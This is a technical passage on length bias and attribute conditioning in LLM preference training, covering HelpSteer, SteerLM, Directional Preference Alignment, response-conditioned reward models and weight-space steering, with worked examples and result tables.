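In HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues added labels for verbosity and complexity and varied each one. Raising the requested verbosity increased average length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the requested complexity had a smaller effect, moving the reading level from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. NVIDIA released the 70-billion-parameter model with user controls for verbosity, complexity and creativity.

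These tests show that the verbosity label controls length, but not that the helpfulness label no longer does. Testing that would require varying helpfulness while holding verbosity fixed. The closest evidence is an ablation in which Wang and colleagues trained the model on the same Open Assistant responses with different sets of labels. When generating responses, they set creativity, humour and toxicity to 0 and all other labels to 4, the maximum.

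| Labels in training | Average characters | MT Bench | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 604 | 6.29 | 0.493 |
| Open Assistant labels only | 825 | 6.90 | 0.539 |
| All except verbosity | 1,022 | 7.07 | 0.522 |
| All except correctness | 1,175 | 6.92 | 0.547 |
| All except helpfulness | 1,086 | 7.17 | 0.575 |
| All | 1,193 | 7.54 | 0.561 |

The model in the second row has labels for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity, but none for length, and its answers are 37% longer than those of the unlabelled model. Conditioning also lengthened answers in the later HelpSteer2 experiment with Open Assistant data, but a request for average verbosity could explain that result. Here there was no such request, so the extra length must have come with the other labels. It may still be legitimate, because both quality measures rose too.

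Adding the verbosity label to the others raised response length from 1,022 to 1,193 characters, as expected when maximum verbosity is requested. It also raised the TruthfulQA score, which extra words can't inflate. That fits the theory that a separate length label helps the other labels reflect quality, but MT Bench scores fell whichever label the researchers removed, so the benefit may not be specific to verbosity.

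Removing the helpfulness label shortened answers by 107 characters, even though the verbosity request stayed at 4. If the verbosity label had fully accounted for length, removing the helpfulness label should not have changed it. Some length could have remained tied to helpfulness, because the top verbosity rating has no upper limit on length and a model predicted the ratings. With one training run per row, the difference could also be due to chance.

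HelpSteer's coherence label also gives some protection against padding. Its guidelines require a coherent response to contain no redundant or repeated information, so asking for maximum coherence partly means asking the model not to repeat itself.

### Why the default went from 4 to 2

HelpSteer's raters had seen mostly terse responses, so the top verbosity rating usually meant a fuller answer. This is probably why setting verbosity and complexity to 4 worked well.

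*HelpSteer2* lowered both settings to 2 because its responses were longer and more complex than those in the earlier dataset. A verbosity of 4 was about equally unusual in the two datasets, at 2.7 and 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, but it stood for a longer response in the new one. A verbosity of 2 was exactly the average in the new data, so the new default resembles the linear example's request for average length.

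A verbosity setting therefore can't be carried over from one dataset to another without checking how many words it corresponds to. A developer who kept the old default after collecting longer responses would request far more text.

### How SteerLM 2.0 trains a model to follow its labels

A model that follows its verbosity label only loosely gets little protection from it, which is the problem SteerLM 2.0 addresses.

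The reward model gives each response a decimal score for every attribute, but the labels are whole numbers. *HelpSteer2* therefore uses a beta distribution, a bell-like curve, to turn each score into probabilities for the possible labels. For a score in the middle of the scale, the curve's spread is about 0.4 of a rating point, so nearby labels also get some probability.

These probabilities enter the weight $w$ described earlier, which each of the ten responses sampled for a prompt receives. The program rescales the ten weights to add up to one, giving $w'$, and computes a second set:

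$$b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i \mid a, x)}{Q'(y_i \mid a, x)}$$

Here $Q'$ is the conditioned model that wrote the responses and $Q_\theta$ is the model being trained. After the same rescaling, each response's probability goes up or down in proportion to $w'_i - b'_i$.

In an invented example, a user requests high helpfulness and average verbosity, and there are three possible responses. One is helpful and of average length, one is helpful but too long, and one is unhelpful. They fit the request with probabilities of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and are otherwise equally likely. The weights, rescaled to sum to one, are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. At the start $Q_\theta$ equals $Q'$, so every $b'$ is one third. Training pushes the first response up by 0.42 and each of the others down by 0.21. The overly long response loses probability even though it is helpful, which wouldn't happen in ordinary imitation.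 As the model approaches the target, the two sets of weights converge and the updates shrink to zero.

*HelpSteer2* used only its default combination of labels in this training. The MT Bench score rose slightly, from 8.17 to 8.24 after one round and 8.28 after two. A user who requests a different verbosity may benefit less, because the extra training never included such requests.

### Requests that no answer can satisfy

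When a model takes several labels, users can ask for combinations that no real response has. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to SteerLM in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. Their example is a request for a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with maximum helpfulness and minimal verbosity. It may be impossible to write such a helpful summary in very few words. The model has no suitable examples to imitate, so its output may not follow either label.

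A scorer biased against short answers makes this worse, because a short answer then needs higher quality to reach the same score. The table shows the effect for a score of 2.45 in the linear example with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0$.

| Requested length (standard deviations from the mean) | Expected rise in quality | Responses of that length scoring 2.45 or more |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.36 | 0.4% |
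| 0 | 1.96 | 1.4% |
| +1 | 1.56 | 4.1% |

The short request has about a tenth as many examples as the long one, and it requires quality that the model may be unable to produce. The model might therefore write a longer answer than requested, or a short one of ordinary quality, even though the short request gives the best answers in theory.

SteerLM's final round of training reduces the problem by using only combinations of labels that occur somewhere in the data, but a combination that suits one prompt can still be impossible for another. HelpSteer's verbosity ratings also help because they are relative to the prompt, so a low setting can allow more words for the plot of a play than for a date.

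### Directional Preference Alignment

Wang, Lin and colleagues' own method, Directional Preference Alignment, replaces the requested ratings with a requested trade-off. The user supplies two weights, $v_1$ for helpfulness and $v_2$ for verbosity, with $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$, so the pair describes a direction and not a size. The reward for a response is

$$R = v_1\,r_{\text{help}} + v_2\,r_{\text{verb}}$$

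Suppose one answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and another scores 62 and 40. With weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on verbosity, the first wins by 70 to 62. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the second wins by 25.6 to 20. A user can request any direction, because some answer always has the highest reward. But a direction doesn't set a level, so a user can favour shorter answers but can't request 100 words.

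The researchers drew directions evenly between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), so the weight on verbosity is never positive. They saw no need to encourage length because helpful answers already tend to be longer.

Training ran for four rounds on Mistral-7B. A SteerLM-style model wrote the first set of candidate responses. In later rounds, the latest model wrote 16 responses to each prompt for each of five directions, and the researchers kept only the highest-reward response for each direction. They then trained a fresh copy of the supervised starting model on these responses, with the direction written in the system prompt. Original responses made up about 15% of the training data, to limit forgetting.

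This differs from reward-token conditioning because the label records the preference under which the response won, rather than a score it received, and because the model never trains on the losing responses.

The direction (1, 0) can still favour long answers, because the helpfulness score may itself favour them. In the linear example, the total weight on length relative to helpfulness is $\beta + v_2/v_1$. The table shows the effect of choosing the best of 16 responses once, assuming that the verbosity score measures length exactly.

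| Direction (helpfulness, verbosity) | Total weight on length | Rise in quality | Rise in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |
| (0.89, −0.45) | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | −0.5 | 1.44 | −0.72 |

The middle direction cancels the bias exactly, just as subtracting a length penalty from the score does. Finding it requires an estimate of $\beta$, which a user choosing a direction by taste is unlikely to have. The developer can change the direction after training if the first estimate proves wrong, which is an advantage over a corrected score.

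On 2,000 validation prompts, the method gave higher helpfulness at a given verbosity than SteerLM, the supervised model and a DPO-trained version of the same model. Each round also improved on the last. But the reward model that selected the training responses also scored this test, so the test favours the method trained most directly on that model's selections. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge on AlpacaEval, the method still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4 Turbo rate responses differently.

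The comparison with SteerLM also tests two changes at once. The new method uses directions instead of ratings, and it trains on the best of many samples, which SteerLM did not do in this test. Training SteerLM on similarly selected responses would show how much the directions contribute.

Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the reward model and could amplify its biases during training. The verbosity score also depends on the reward model, which learned to rate verbosity from HelpSteer's short responses and may be less accurate on the answers it rated from other sources.

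### Length requirements in the comparison

Another approach asks the scorer to judge whether an answer meets an explicit length requirement. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Cai, Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured longer answers but did no better than chance at recognising which of two answers obeyed a word limit.

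An ordinary training pair contains one prompt and two responses. Cai and colleagues add pairs that contain one response and two prompts. For a preferred response $y_w$, they write a version of the prompt, $x_1$, with a length requirement that the response breaks. For a rejected response $y_l$, they write a version, $x_2$, with a requirement that it meets. The added loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x_1,y_w)\big)-\lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

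where $\lambda$ balances the two parts. A preferred answer of 120 words should lose points when the prompt asks for at most 80, and a rejected answer of 60 words should gain them. The response is identical on both sides of each comparison, so the model can't succeed by preferring long text. It has to compare the length with the requirement.

Both parts are necessary because, with only one, models learned to react to the presence of a length requirement, whether or not the response met it.

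To test quality, the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite answer pairs so that the better answer was longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. The accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs rose from 59.3% with ordinary training to 73.1%. ODIN reached 67.6%. The reward model's accuracy on length requirements rose from 52.9% to 92.3%.

They also applied the idea directly to language models through DPO. The next table shows results for prompts that set a maximum length, which averaged 180 words. LIFT-plus is a simpler method that adds length instructions to ordinary pairs of responses. Wins are against the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

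| Training | Answers within the limit | Average words | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 89.7% | 137 | 32.2% |
| LIFT-plus | 100% | 24 | 3.0% |
| Response-conditioned DPO | 100% | 108 | 50.8% |

LIFT-plus trained the model to write very little whenever it was given a maximum length. A model can therefore follow a length label perfectly and still give almost useless answers, so a test of any verbosity label should measure quality at every setting.

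Without a length limit, response-conditioned DPO won 44.6% of comparisons against the starting model, compared with 28.4% for ordinary DPO. The judge, GPT-4o, was told to favour concise answers, which helps methods that shorten them. But average length fell only from 261 to 228 words, so brevity probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The experiments cover models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Unlike a reward token, the requirement specifies a length rather than a score, and the user can leave it out. The retrained scorer could also produce the scores for reward tokens, which would correct those scores before training.

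### Separate directions in the weights

Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, moves the control from the prompt to the model's weights. The method trains one change to the weights for helpfulness and another for verbosity, using DPO on separate sets of 6,000 pairs. At use, a developer adds them in any proportion:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \lambda_1\tau_{\text{help}} + \lambda_2\tau_{\text{verb}}$$

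Here $\theta_0$ is the original set of weights, the two $\tau$ terms are the learned changes and the $\lambda$ terms set their strength. To make the changes combine predictably, Erdogan trains them in the tangent space, which approximates the model's output as a linear function of its weights. The comparison method trains and combines ordinary weight changes.

The table shows how the reward model released for Directional Preference Alignment scored answers to 100 prompts. The helpfulness change stayed at full strength throughout.

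| Strength of verbosity change | Tangent space: helpfulness | Tangent space: verbosity | Ordinary: helpfulness | Ordinary: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 20.6 | 33.1 | 10.0 |

At strength 3, the tangent-space model was much less verbose with the verbosity change than without it, and about equally helpful. Verbosity rose before it fell, so the control was not smooth. Some measurements are also hard to trust. With the ordinary helpfulness change alone, the published helpfulness score is 31.5 in one sweep and about 51 in two others, although all three use the same setting and generate text without random sampling.

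The model had only 1 billion parameters, and Erdogan could not compare the method with Directional Preference Alignment because the full training code was not public. The helpfulness change, $\tau_{\text{help}}$, can still contain a preference for length or style despite the separate verbosity change, because the helpfulness pairs came from GPT-4's ratings.

### Features without a label

A verbosity label does not directly control bold text, hedging or a confident tone, and it can even strengthen those shortcuts. Suppose the scorer in the linear example gives bold text the same weight as length, 0.5, and bold text is unrelated to length or quality. Requesting a score two standard deviations above the mean then raises quality by 1.51, and length and bold text by 0.76 each. If the user fixes length at its mean and requests the same score, quality rises by 1.76 and bold text by 0.88, because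 length no longer contributes to the increase in score.

Fixing length may partly limit unlabelled features that usually accompany long answers, possibly including lists. A length label is unlikely to limit bolding or the removal of hedges, because bolding a few words adds no length and removing a hedge shortens the answer.

The HelpSteer ablation gives weak evidence of this kind of shift. Without the correctness label, the reading level of answers rose from 8.7 to 9.0 while MT Bench scores fell. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can learn to sound sophisticated without being accurate. The difference is small and comes from single runs.

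Dong and colleagues cite earlier chat models conditioned on tone, using emotions such as "Joyful" or styles such as "Curious" and "Sympathetic", but only for narrow tasks and with one attribute at a time. With their own method, SteerLM, raising the requested toxicity from 0 to 9 increased the average Perspective API score from 0.063 to 0.104.

SteerLM's humour label changed more than tone. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a long list of activities at low humour settings, but at the maximum it answered "By spending it with you, of course!" When asked for a joke, it told one at the maximum, but at 6 or below it said it didn't know any. The model had apparently learned to associate the label with whatever else distinguished funny responses in the training data, including their length and whether they told a joke. These are only two prompts, but a label for confidence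 or formatting could affect content in the same way.

Adding labels also makes each combination rarer. Five attributes with five levels each have 3,125 combinations, and three more such attributes raise that to 390,625. Models can generalise across combinations, but they need examples that separate the features. If every confident answer in the data is also correct, a model can't learn the difference between confidence and correctness, even if each has its own label.

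Another problem with hand-picked labels, according to Castillo and colleagues, is that developers who later need a new one have to retrain from the start. The researchers instead took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into many separate features. From 65,536 features they kept 16,261, merged similar ones and selected 844 groups. During training, the labels cover only some of the features present or absent in a passage, so a user doesn't have to specify every one.

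This covers far more than a list of five attributes, but it may miss the most common habits of style, such as a tone shared by most of the text. The selection removed features active in more than half of all passages, along with generic groups that would otherwise appear in nearly every set of labels. The labels also contain no quality score, so the experiment doesn't test whether they would make such a score independent of style.

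A program can label the simplest features by counting words, bold phrases and hedges in every training response, so a developer needs neither raters nor an autoencoder for them. Counting also avoids the noise of a model's ratings. Choosing which values to request is harder. A developer can always request a moderate amount of bold text with little harm, but always requesting zero hedges would mean requesting confident answers to questions the model can't answer.

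Castillo and colleagues' model avoids such choices by predicting its own features when the user leaves them unset. With a quality label in the input, that could bring the shortcut back, because the model would predict the style that usually accompanies the top score. A safer procedure would choose the style from the prompt alone, before the model sees the requested score:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r_{\text{high}}, s)$$

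Here $s$ is the level of the style feature. Conditioning on the top score then selects better answers within each style and keeps the same mix of styles as the training data. If good answers to a prompt really do contain more hedging than bad ones, this procedure removes that difference too.
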